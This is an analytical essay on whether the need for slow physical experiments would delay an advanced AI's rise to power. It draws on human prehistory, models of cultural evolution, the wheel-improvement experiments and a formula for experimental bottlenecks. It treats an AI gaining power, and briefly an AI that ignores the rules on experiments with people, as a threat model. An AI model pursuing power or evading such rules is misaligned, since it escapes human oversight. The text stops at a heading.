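# Would physical experiments slow an AI's rise to power? The lesson of humanity's slow ascent

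## The argument from humanity's slow rise, and how to measure an experimental bottleneck

An experimental bottleneck exists where progress depends on how fast someone can test the world, and not on how fast anyone can think. The idea comes up in debates about how quickly an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could gain power. Forecasts of a sudden rise usually start from speed of thought: software that reasons far faster than a person, running in thousands of copies, might invent in weeks what would take human scientists decades. Sceptics reply that inventing also means building things, trying them and waiting, and that fast thought does not make a chemical react or a cell divide any sooner. One version of their case draws on the human past, and it goes roughly like this:

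1. People with brains much like ours have existed for about 300,000 years.
2. Humans came to dominate the planet only in a small, recent part of that time.
3. So something other than individual intelligence set the pace.
4. That something was slow testing against the physical world: trial, error and feedback.
5. An AI would face the same limit, however fast it thinks.

If all five hold, an AI's rise to power would be slow as well.

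The dates are approximate, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. Premise 3 follows from the first two in a limited form. If brains stayed much the same while human power grew enormously, differences in brains cannot account for the growth. Intelligence still mattered, since no other animal built a city in the same 300,000 years, but human-level intelligence was not enough on its own to bring power quickly. This leaves open what a mind well above that level could do.

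Premises 4 and 5 need separate evidence. Premise 4 is about history, and there are rival explanations for humanity's slow rise, such as small populations and unstable climates. Premise 5 is about machines, and either premise could be true without the other. Perhaps slow testing did hold people back, but only because they chose their tests badly, forgot the results and had no theory to suggest what to try next. A better reasoner would then need far fewer tests. Or perhaps premise 4 is wrong because small, scattered groups kept losing what they had learned, but an AI designing a new alloy would still have to wait for the furnace. Even if both premises are true, 300,000 years is not an estimate of an AI's wait, because an AI starts with the written results of a vast number of past experiments, which the first humans lacked.

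### The case for waiting

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has made what is probably the strongest current case for premise 5. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at proposing hypotheses that pass their tests, given fixed starting knowledge and a fixed computing budget. On this definition, intelligence affects which experiment a researcher runs next but not how long the experiment takes.

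Luuk uses Archimedes as a historical illustration. On a scale from prehistoric knowledge at step 0 to the theory of relativity at step 1,000, he places Archimedes at about step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. Archimedes lacked algebraic notation, calculus, the planetary observations of Brahe and Kepler, and the Michelson–Morley experiment on light, and Luuk holds that pure reasoning could not have replaced them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind offer a similar thought experiment in *From AGI to ASI*. They imagine a modern AI model trained on the usual quantity of text, all of it limited to science from before Newton, and think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity.

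The Archimedes list includes both products of thought and measurements, though. A fast enough thinker might have produced notation and calculus alone. The sceptic's argument depends on the measurements, which are the planetary records and the light experiment.

Luuk also built a simulation. An agent faces 100 real hypotheses, a tenth of which it already knows to be true, and 900 worthless ones. Some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1: with probability β it picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the candidates is productive, the chance that the next pick is a productive one is

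π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r.

The faster agent's advantage is its π divided by the slower agent's. If β is 0.9 for one agent and 0.1 for the other, and half of all candidates are productive, the advantage is 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7. If only one in a hundred is productive, it is 0.901 / 0.109, or about 8.3. As good ideas become rarer still, the ratio approaches a limit of 9. Intelligence therefore matters most where most ideas are bad, as they are in much of science.

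In the scenario meant to represent physical research, each test takes 100 units of time. The agent with β = 0.1 needed 8,753 units on average to make every discovery open to it, and the agent with β = 0.9 needed 979. An agent that chose tests perfectly still needed 902 units, or about nine tests in a row, and no better choice of tests could reduce that.

The ceiling of 9 comes from the choice of 0.9 and 0.1, and the simulation doesn't measure β for a human scientist or for an AI. With a weaker baseline agent, the ceiling is 100 or 1,000. The floor is a more serious result, but it depends on two assumptions: that each test confirms at most one hypothesis, and that a test takes equally long whoever designs it. Luuk calls the second "the model's strongest structural commitment". He grants that a superintelligent system might design tests that check several hypotheses at once, find cheaper proxies,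 or develop a theory that lets it deduce what would otherwise require an experiment. He answers that someone must first check any new method against the slow old one. That seems right, but the check needs to be done only once, and every later test then runs faster. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves this possibility out. He also makes an exception for purely digital work, where a test can run at the speed of a computer.

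One objection is that an AI could rely on reasoning instead of experiments. Luuk replies that a prediction becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it, as when physicists detected the Higgs boson in 2012 after theorists had predicted it in 1964. This is reasonable as an account of science but less convincing as an account of power, because someone can act on a correct prediction before it is confirmed if they accept the risk of being wrong. The size of that risk depends on the field.

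Some delays are social rather than physical. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that some knowledge, in areas from drug testing to economic policy, comes only from experiments on people or organisations. They expect societies to refuse to scale up such experiments rapidly. An AI that ignored the rules would escape part of this limit, but it would still need people or organisations to experiment on.

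### The opposite reading

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the past. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) compares people with other animals. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests variants by whether they survive. People can use a mental model of the world to work out a plan's consequences and drop a bad plan without trying it. Vinge thinks this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. On his view, a machine that did this much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. He thus attributes the advantage of intelligence to avoiding physical tests, a confidence in thought that the writer Kevin Kelly later called "thinkism".

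Vinge and the sceptics are partly talking about different stretches of time. Compared with the pace of evolution, 300,000 years is quick. But people could presumably ask "what if" throughout that period, so that ability alone cannot explain why humans became powerful so late. Vinge is drawing an analogy, and no measurement supports his "thousands of times".

Vinge doubts that a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years of its own experience, would arrive at any human insight. He therefore separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better mind. The sceptical argument works best against weak superhumanity, because a mind that is only faster still has to run the same tests as a slow one, while a better mind may not have to.

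An inner trial is only as good as the model behind it, and that model has to be learned somehow. *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that practice is useful only because it reveals how an environment works, so someone who learns this another way gains nothing more from practice. For example, a newcomer who hears the rules of noughts and crosses will see that the centre is a good first move without playing a game.

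One reader replied with an analogy to pinball. A real table has worn bumpers and an uneven surface that no database records, so no mind, however capable, could play it expertly from a photograph. But a superintelligence wouldn't need the thousands of games a human does. It could roll the ball over the whole surface from a few directions, film the result and work out the rest. The reader concluded that a superintelligence could greatly reduce the number of experiments but not eliminate them, and that the real dispute is whether 500 years of research would shrink to five weeks or to fifty years. Settling that requires some way to measure the experimental bottleneck.

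### A formula for the wait

Suppose a project advances in rounds. A round is one cycle of designing a test, running it and learning from the result before choosing the next. Then the total time is

T = N × (d + e),

where N is the number of rounds that must follow one another, d is the thinking time in each, and e is the latency, meaning the time from starting an experiment to having its result. (Real rounds differ in length, in which case one adds them up, but the simple form will do.) In these terms premise 4 is the claim that N × e, far more than N × d, filled the long human past. Premise 5 is the claim that an AI could reduce neither N nor e by much. Luuk's floor is N × e with N at its smallest possible value and d at zero.

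Take a project of 50 rounds, each with 4 days of thinking and 10 days of testing.

| Situation | Physical rounds | Thinking per round (days) | Testing per round (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 4 | 10 | 700 |
| Thinking takes no time | 50 | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Better choice of tests as well | 15 | 0 | 10 | 150 |
| Simulation replaces 10 of the 15 rounds | 5 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

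Infinitely fast thinking alone makes this project only 1.4 times as fast, so the sceptic is right about thinking speed. The larger savings come from needing fewer rounds of experiments. Choosing tests better and learning more from each result reduces the number needed, and a computer model then replaces most of those that remain. The project ends up 14 times as fast, even though each physical experiment still takes 10 days.

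The second row of the table is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this law, any part of a job that cannot go faster limits the speed-up of the whole. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 90 per cent of scientific labour is routine and the other tenth must stay slow and sequential, the overall gain cannot exceed about ten times, which fits the forecast. The paper puts the slow tenth in insight and treats running assays as something AI can speed up. Someone who expects experiments to be the bottleneck would do the reverse. The cap is the same in both cases, so identifying the part that AI cannot speed up matters more than the percentages.

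The last row of the table is also the easiest to misuse. Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory writes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before they reach an experiment, but that its predictions depend on measurements from the world. Someone must already have shown that the model is accurate in the region where the new project will use it. The 50 days exclude that work and the time the simulation takes to run. Some systems also can't be simulated precisely over longer periods, and Genewein and colleagues give new organisms and complex weather systems as examples.

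Automation can reduce only part of the latency. It can't change reaction rates, but it can reduce some of the specimen preparation and safety review that DeBardeleben lists among the things that must happen before an instrument can run. If preparation and queues took 6 of the 10 days in the example, robots and better scheduling could shorten those 6 but not the other 4. In mathematics and parts of computer science, e can be very small from the start because ideas can be both developed and checked on a computer.

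### What parallel copies buy

So far each round has included one experiment. An AI that can run many copies of itself might also run many experiments at once. This would raise throughput, the number of experiments a laboratory can run in a given time. Higher throughput can reduce the number of rounds needed, but it involves a tradeoff.

Imagine a device with a dial of 1,024 settings that fails below some unknown threshold and works at or above it. With one test per round, the best way to find the threshold is to test the middle of the remaining range and discard half of it each time. This takes 10 rounds, because halving 1,024 settings ten times leaves one. With 31 tests per round, the first round narrows the threshold to one of 32 stretches of 32 settings, and the second finds the exact setting. With 1,023 tests per round, one round is enough.

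| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time, at 10 days per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 days |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 20 days |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 10 days |

In general, k tests in a round divide the remaining possibilities into k + 1 groups. Cutting the time from 100 days to 20 takes about six times as many tests, and cutting it from 20 days to 10 increases the number by a further factor of more than sixteen. Good theory can reduce the number of tests needed. If calculation could first narrow the threshold to 32 neighbouring settings, 31 tests would find it in a single round.

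The dial is a favorable case for parallel testing because the experimenter knows every possible test in advance. Often, though, a second experiment needs a material, an instrument or an idea that only the first can supply. Luuk makes this point in answering the objection from parallel experiments. He argues that earlier discoveries support later ones, so a wider search does not necessarily bring the decisive result sooner. Even where parallel tests work, extra copies of an AI add thinkers, not equipment. The copies would have to take turns unless they had 1,023 devices for the 1,023 tests, or at least enough benches, samples and power to run that many trials together. With that equipment they could finish in 10 days, and adding a million more copies would not shorten that time.

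## Prehistory: what held back people with modern brains

According to premise 4 of the sceptic's argument, people were intelligent enough to gain power long before they did, but having to test ideas slowly in the physical world held them back. Archaeologists can roughly date the main steps in their rise.

| Years ago | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 315,000 | People with modern-looking faces and long, low skulls live at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco |
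| About 160,000 | People at Herto in Ethiopia have brains of present-day size |
| About 90,000 | Many "modern" behaviours appear in southern Africa, then vanish |
| About 45,000 | Similar behaviours appear in western Eurasia |
| About 11,500 | Farming begins in south-west Asia, and later in several other regions independently |
| A little over 5,000 | Writing begins |
| About 250 | Industry takes off in Britain |

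Going by these dates, about 96 per cent of the human past passed before anyone farmed, and the industrial era makes up less than 0.1 per cent of it.

The oldest date comes from *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (2017) and is uncertain by 34,000 years either way. The fossils' faces and teeth were much like ours, but their braincases were more primitive. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* explains that specialists disagree about which features make a skull *Homo sapiens*. The figure of 300,000 years is therefore the age of a lineage whose anatomy was still changing.

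Archaeologists use "modern behaviour" as a label for a cluster of things such as beads, pigments and finely made tools. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence and found that these innovations appeared at different times in different regions, not all at once as many researchers had once expected. They lasted for different periods, with long stretches in which little changed. Some of the gaps may come from poor preservation. The anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes points out that recent foragers make much of what they own from materials that rot, so missing artefacts are weak evidence that people lacked the ability to make them. But farms and cities leave traces, and nobody has found any from the first 280,000 years.

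### Did slow tests fill the time?

For premise 4 to hold, the number of rounds multiplied by the latency in the time formula must be close to 300,000 years. The latency was short for most Stone Age technology. A toolmaker who strikes a stone in a new way can see within minutes whether the edge is any good, and a hunter can try out a new spear in a day. Crops are slower because each trial takes a growing season. But even if turning a wild grass into a crop took 3,000 harvests, each building on the one before, that would be only 1 per cent of the time available. Latency alone could explain the delay only if farming required a hundred earlier projects of the same length, one after another, and it is hard to say what they would have been.

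Some feedback was slow. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a root crop that releases cyanide unless cooks treat it at length. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining poison can do harm over years. A cook who skipped the other steps would notice nothing at first and might never connect the later illness with the way the cassava was prepared. Thinking faster would not have made the symptoms appear sooner. But a modern chemist can measure the cyanide the same day, so the delay came partly from lacking the theory and the instrument.

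The essay *Limits to Learning* makes the sceptic's historical case at length. It treats culture as a store of past trial and error, and argues that people find the few ideas that work only through painstaking testing. Two of its examples are the Romans, who never invented the Hindu-Arabic number system, and Einstein, who never thought of putting wheels on a suitcase. Neither invention had to wait for a slow experiment. A Roman could have tried out place-value arithmetic on a wax tablet in an afternoon. People lacked the idea, or a society willing to adopt it. A third example supports the case better. Arctic explorers starved in places where the Inuit lived well, because the explorers lacked Inuit knowledge of shelter, hunting and clothing. This shows how valuable stored knowledge is, but not how much of the time it took to build was spent waiting for results.

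Slow testing also does not easily explain the reversals in southern Africa, where knowledge seems to have disappeared. If waiting for results were the only limit, knowledge would build up slowly but would not be lost. The population explanations start from that problem.

### Small and scattered groups

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a ratchet, in which each generation keeps what it inherits and adds to it. Other apes have traditions too, but researchers have found no sign that such a ratchet has taken chimpanzees beyond tools with three parts.

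Skills accumulate over generations only if enough people hold each one. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, simulated groups whose members learn from one another and sometimes move between groups. Groups with high and low skill could exist side by side for long periods. The level of skill each group could sustain depended on local population density and migration. The model predicts that complex behaviour will appear where populations become dense or well connected enough, and will vanish if they thin out, without any change in people's brains.

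Powell and colleagues then used genetic data to estimate past populations, and found that densities were similar in Africa, Europe and the Middle East when modern behaviour first appeared in each. According to a summary by the blogger Dienekes (2009), the paper also cites evidence that a worse climate would have reduced African densities at about the time the behaviour disappeared there.

The match is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of regions, and genetic estimates of ancient population size are rough. Better tools could also have increased the population by feeding more people. Models in which growth speeds up with population include effects in both directions. Some archaeologists have little confidence in the whole approach and think that something other than population must explain the changes in complexity. Scerri and Will are more sympathetic, giving population size and contact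 between groups a key role among several causes. They think that people took many millennia to reach the "critical mass" for a ratchet.

### Skills lost in Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia around 12,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the islanders then lost a series of useful skills over about 8,000 years. The likely losses include bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs. His model of how this could happen has four steps:

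1. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one.
2. Copying is hard, so a typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α.
3. Learners vary by an amount β, and a few do better than their model through luck or a good guess.
4. The best of the N new learners becomes the model for the next generation.

With the bell-like but lopsided distribution that Henrich assumes for the learners' results, average skill changes in each generation by

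Δ = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N),

where ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. The first term is the loss from poor copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, because the best of a thousand attempts will usually beat the best of ten. Skill holds steady when the two cancel, at a population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

A group smaller than N* gets worse at the skill, and a larger one improves. The threshold rises steeply with difficulty. If α is 5 times β, it is about 83 learners; at 7 times it is about 616, and at 9 times about 4,550. An isolated group of 4,000 would keep the two easier skills and gradually lose the hardest, even though nobody had become less intelligent. These ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured α and β for a boomerang. *Demography and cultural gain / loss*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the model, points out that small groups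 also lose skills by chance.

Critics dispute both the model's assumptions and the history. Learners may not know who is best or may not have access to that person, and islanders may have dropped a tool because they no longer needed it. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that foragers' toolkits depend more on how risky it is to get food in a place than on how many people live there. Henrich defended the model against him in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). Defenders also cite studies that link population size with rates of innovation. Tasmania is a single case and can't settle the matter, but the model does establish that a shortage of people *could* undo progress without any failure of intelligence.

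The model leaves out testing almost entirely. In it, people improve a tool when a copy happens to turn out better than the original, and everyone can tell which copy is better. Laboratory tests of tool improvement examine that step directly. If Henrich is right about Tasmania, though, the islanders' problem was keeping techniques that their ancestors had already found.

### An ice-age climate without farms

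In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001), Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger instead attribute the late start of farming to conditions in the last ice age. It was dry, and the air held less carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. The climate also swung sharply over short periods, so people who came to depend on a crop could have lost it before they learned how to manage it. Warmer and steadier conditions arrived about 11,700 years ago. After that, they argue, farming was bound to spread in the long run, because farmers could outnumber their neighbours.

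This account predicts no lasting farming anywhere during the ice age and several separate beginnings after it, which is what archaeologists find. People began farming independently in south-west Asia, China, New Guinea and parts of the Americas, all within several thousand years. Slow experimentation can't easily explain that timing, because peoples with little or no contact would all have had to finish a very long series of trials in the same small part of the human past.

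Climate can't fully explain why farming took so long to appear. An earlier warm period, from roughly 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, lasted longer than the present one has so far, but nobody has found farms from that time. Perhaps populations were still too small, or people lacked knowledge that their descendants had by the end of the ice age. Even after the present warm period began, industry took another 11,000 years or so to develop.

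Delays caused by the physical world are easier to see in that last stretch. James Watt thought of his improved steam engine in 1765, but commercial engines weren't in use until 1776. Part of the delay was that he needed a large cylinder with an accurate bore, and the ironmaster John Wilkinson didn't develop a machine that could make one until the mid-1770s. Examples like this support the sceptic, but they involve delays of years or decades, not hundreds of thousands of years.

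### Brains that kept changing

All of these explanations assume that brains stayed much the same. If they didn't, premise 3 may be wrong, because the speed of humanity's rise might have depended on how fast intelligence improved. The human past would then be a worse precedent for an AI rising slowly, since humans would have gained power only once their minds improved.

In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) used CT scans to study the inside of 20 fossil skulls. They found that brain size was already in the present-day range 300,000 years ago, but brain shape changed gradually, and brains became as round as ours only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. This timing roughly matches the spread of modern behaviour, and they think genetic changes in early brain development caused the change in shape.

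Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, explain the same skulls differently. The brain almost stops growing at five or six, while the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood, so if early brains had a different shape, children's skulls should show it. The researchers compared fossil children from Ethiopia and the Levant with living children and found no significant difference inside the braincase, although fossil adults did differ from living adults. They conclude that larger faces, and perhaps heavier chewing, changed the skull around a brain that was already like ours by 160,000 years ago.

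This is a serious objection to the idea of a late change, but the sample included only three fossil children, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The inside of a skull also does not show how the brain was wired.

Living people also provide evidence that the modern brain is old. Geneticists estimate that the oldest split between living human populations happened more than 200,000 years ago, yet children from all of them can learn any modern language or trade. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had this capacity, although later mixing could have spread a newer change. Longrich, in *When did humans evolve to become fully human?*, also argues from fossils and DNA that brains may have become modern before artefacts did. Biological change is a poor explanation for farming too, because farming arose separately in New Guinea and the Americas. Their peoples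 had been apart for tens of thousands of years, and the same improvement would have had to reach both. The brain may still have changed after 300,000 years ago, but that probably can't explain the last 12,000 years, when most of the growth in human power took place.

### Does the power lie in brains or in civilisation?

François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, argues in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have had little knowledge to work with. Chollet concludes that the current bottleneck is our environment, not our brains. He expects an AI to add to civilisation and speed it up somewhat, but does not think it could race ahead alone.

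Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He objects that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, yet humans still became far more capable than chimpanzees. He agrees that any mind needs some experience to master a particular problem, but denies that it must therefore need a lot of experience, or decades of it.

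Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. In three days, without studying any human games, it surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many centuries. He sees no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same with scientific reasoning. *Limits to Learning* attributes the program's success to data. AlphaGo Zero knew the rules exactly and could play against itself as often as it liked. It played nearly five million games in those three days, far more than any person could. It still learned by trial and error, but each trial took very little time or effort, unlike a trial in wheat breeding.

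Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster inside a simulated world. They have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI progress might go 50 times faster instead of 1,000. AI research is a favourable case because so much of it happens on computers. His guess doesn't cover drug development or materials science, which need the experiments he rules out.

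Chollet is right that a brain like ours was not enough, and the long prehistoric delay is good evidence for that. But his forecast for AI also depends on the assumption that no mind could use civilisation's stored knowledge much better than people do, and prehistory provides no test of that assumption.

### A bottleneck that only humans had

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, explains the same history by the removal of one unusual obstacle. His post *Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* is about whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, as human abilities seem to have done. When an animal dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost. Its offspring inherit genes, which change very slowly. Culture let people pass on some of their learning directly.

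Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two small updates per second for 20 years, or roughly 1.2 billion in a generation. If only one in 10,000 of these reaches the common stock of culture, that is still more than 100,000 useful updates per generation, compared with a single round of natural selection. The inputs are rough guesses, and an update to a brain is different from a change to a gene. But the direction of the effect is plausible, because once some learning survived death, much that had previously been lost could accumulate.

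AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale, so Pope expects no jump of the same kind or size from this cause. He does not rule out a fast rise by other routes, such as AIs speeding up AI research or collecting new data for themselves. As an example of the second, he imagines an AI that gathers and analyses biological data in a very fast cycle. Premise 5 would apply there, because the speed of the cycle depends on how soon the cells give a result.

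Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, calls Pope's account of evolution something between "speculative" and "wrong". In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, he points out that many animals pass things on without genes, through teaching, imitation and the places they build. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal acts and when it watches another do the same. Kulveit thinks these could carry a great deal of information from parent to child. If so, a way to pass on knowledge already existed, and something else was missing. That could have been symbolic language, or culture itself acting as a second kind of evolution that searches through ideas instead of genes.

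He compares the change to plugging a modem into an old telephone line. The wire stays the same, but a better code suddenly lets far more information through. A similar jump could happen among AIs, so he thinks Pope ruled out sudden change too quickly.

The mirror-neuron argument is weaker than it looks, since monkeys have these cells and still imitate little. One commenter also objected that without symbolic language, none of these channels can pass on much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit agreed that language matters but took this as support for his own view, because language is a new *code* and not just more data. His more modest claim holds up well: nobody knows which change started the rise of human culture, so the absence of Pope's particular bottleneck can't show that AI will develop smoothly.

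### Which of these limits would an AI share?

Pope and Kulveit disagree about sudden jumps, but neither attributes the long delay to slow experiments. Most of the limits they discuss would also constrain an AI much less than they constrained early humans. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy exactly. In Henrich's model, exact copying makes α zero, so no skill is lost. It also makes β zero, which removes lucky variation, the only source of improvement in Henrich's model. The copies would therefore gain no skills unless they improved their work in some other way.

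Forgetting is a more complicated case. Kulveit complains that when a person explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat, the model has learned nothing. Saved notes solve part of this problem and further training can solve more, but a system with permanent memory doesn't necessarily learn from each experience.

Large numbers of AIs are easier to supply, given enough computers. But a million identical copies may tend to have the same ideas, and *The origins of human cumulative culture* attributes much of humanity's success to combining innovations from groups that were different as well as connected. AI developers might have to create that variety on purpose.

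The limit that remains for an AI is the time physical processes take. Copies of an AI could discuss a new crop for the equivalent of a thousand years and would still need a growing season to see how it did in the field. We can't work out from prehistory how much such waits would slow them down, because people then were also few, scattered, mortal and prone to losing what they knew, which slowed them too. A better estimate has to come from cases where those other limits are weak or where someone has measured them separately.

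## The wheel experiment: improving a tool without understanding it

In Henrich's model of Tasmania, people improve a tool by copying whichever version turns out best, and nobody has to know why it is better. Supporters of the "cultural niche" hypothesis think much of human technology arose this way. Supporters of the rival "cognitive niche" hypothesis give more credit to people's ability to reason about cause and effect. The dispute bears on premise 4 because someone who understands a tool may be able to skip most of the trials that others would need to improve it.

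### Chains of students

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues tested the two views on university students in Lille, France. The students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 settings.

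Each student chose a setting on a computer. An experimenter then moved the weights and released the wheel, and the screen showed its average speed. After five trials the student left, and the next one saw the last two settings and their speeds before starting five trials of their own. Each of the 14 chains had five students and therefore 25 trials. Part of each student's pay depended on how well the next student did, which gave them a reason to pass on good settings.

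Two properties determine the wheel's speed. Its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set spinning, is lowest when the weights are close to the axle. Its centre of mass matters because a wheel that starts with extra weight high up gets a push as that weight falls. The best setting is a compromise, since moving a weight outwards to get the push also raises the inertia.

After the trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or chose "no difference". Five pairs differed in inertia and five in centre of mass.

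| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Average score on the ten pairs | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the chains closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap. The students scored above the 3.3 expected from random guessing, so they knew a little about the wheel, but the last students in the chains understood it no better than the first. The estimated change in score was −0.04 points per student, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.34 to 0.25. At the top of that range, scores would rise by a full point over a chain, so a modest gain is still possible.

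Nobody had 25 trials alone, so the result can't show that a chain does better than one persistent person. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) discuss this common criticism of chain experiments in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*. They doubt the comparison would be fair, because a lone learner gets more practice and loses less information between trials, but may also lose interest. An AI would have both advantages and presumably wouldn't lose interest.

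### When people passed on their theories

The team ran another 14 chains in which each student also wrote a short theory for the next student, completing the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". Speed rose at about the same rate as before. The students' understanding again barely changed, though the last students scored slightly better if they had inherited a theory.

Most of the inherited theories were poor, so the results don't show that theory is useless. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia alone, 17 one about the centre of mass alone, 18 something irrelevant, and only 6 one that covered both properties. The incomplete theories also narrowed what people tried. Students who read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced wheel could do. They did better on the inertia questions and worse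 on the others. Students who read about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern.

*Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment on the same kind of wheel, in which the researchers controlled the quality of the theories. They divided 200 people into five equal groups. One group received a correct theory, two received a partial theory (inertia or centre of mass), one received a misleading theory and one received none. Nobody in the group without a theory worked out the correct one, either before the trials or after five of them. People who received the correct theory or the inertia theory built faster wheels than that group. People who received the centre-of-mass theory did not, partly because they often moved the weights so far out that the wheel failed to complete a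 turn.

Good theories therefore helped, although the advantage on the final trial was small and its interval reached zero. But 30 per cent of the people who received the misleading theory still wrote it down as their own after five trials with accurate feedback. This suggests that people often fail to learn from tests they have already run.

### Objections from Jena, Lyon and Gothenburg

Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History admired the 2019 experiment but thought it compatible with the cognitive niche hypothesis. "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques," he said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. The students had avoided settings that would have reduced both acceleration and speed.

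The experiment's data support him. Most wheels had their centre of mass either on the axle or up and to the right of it, which is where an imbalance helps. Derex and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing the search in this way certainly sped up the improvement. A press release from the French research organisation CNRS wrongly described the settings as "more or less random". The students had useful hunches that they could not turn into correct answers on the test.

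A group in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they point out that "no difference" was never the right answer. Someone who expected each of the three answers to be correct equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time and been wrong each time. That could have hidden part of a gain in understanding, though probably not all of it.

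Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, therefore rebuilt the wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. They also added a control group that never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. They conclude that technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical things work, is important for acquiring and improving techniques. They may be right, but understanding could also have risen because people learn about a wheel by building faster ones. Their result is stronger evidence against the claim that understanding stays flat than it is evidence that understanding causes the improvement.

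Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the task with 90 people in Gothenburg. One group followed the Lille procedure with written theories. Another also had to explain their reasoning aloud, and a third passed on their two best settings instead of their last two. Wheels became faster in all three groups, and the changes in procedure made little difference.

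The Gothenburg team measured understanding in two ways. Scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. The written theories, which the researchers marked from 0 to 4, improved over the first four people in a chain, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. The team concludes that the original test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them. But later participants had read the earlier theories, so some of the improvement could come from copying and polishing a sentence, which takes less understanding than predicting how an unfamiliar wheel will behave.

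Högberg and colleagues also doubt that the task resembles toolmaking. Participants moved sliders on a screen and never touched the wheel, and some were surprised to learn that a real one was in front of them. They could not add a part or invent a different device. A hunter's knowledge of bows comes from a lifetime of handling materials and depends on skills that no 30-minute session can reproduce. These are good reasons not to treat five students as a model of five prehistoric generations, but they don't undermine the narrower finding that a group can improve a device well beyond what its members can explain.

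Some evidence from real toolmakers supports that finding. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers who rely on bows for food, and compared their beliefs about bow design with engineering research. *Cultural evolution*, a commentary on the study, says the results suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding, though the makers may still understand part of how it works. The team had not yet investigated how much of the makers' knowledge came from experience and how much from other people, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021).

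### Fewer trials, or none

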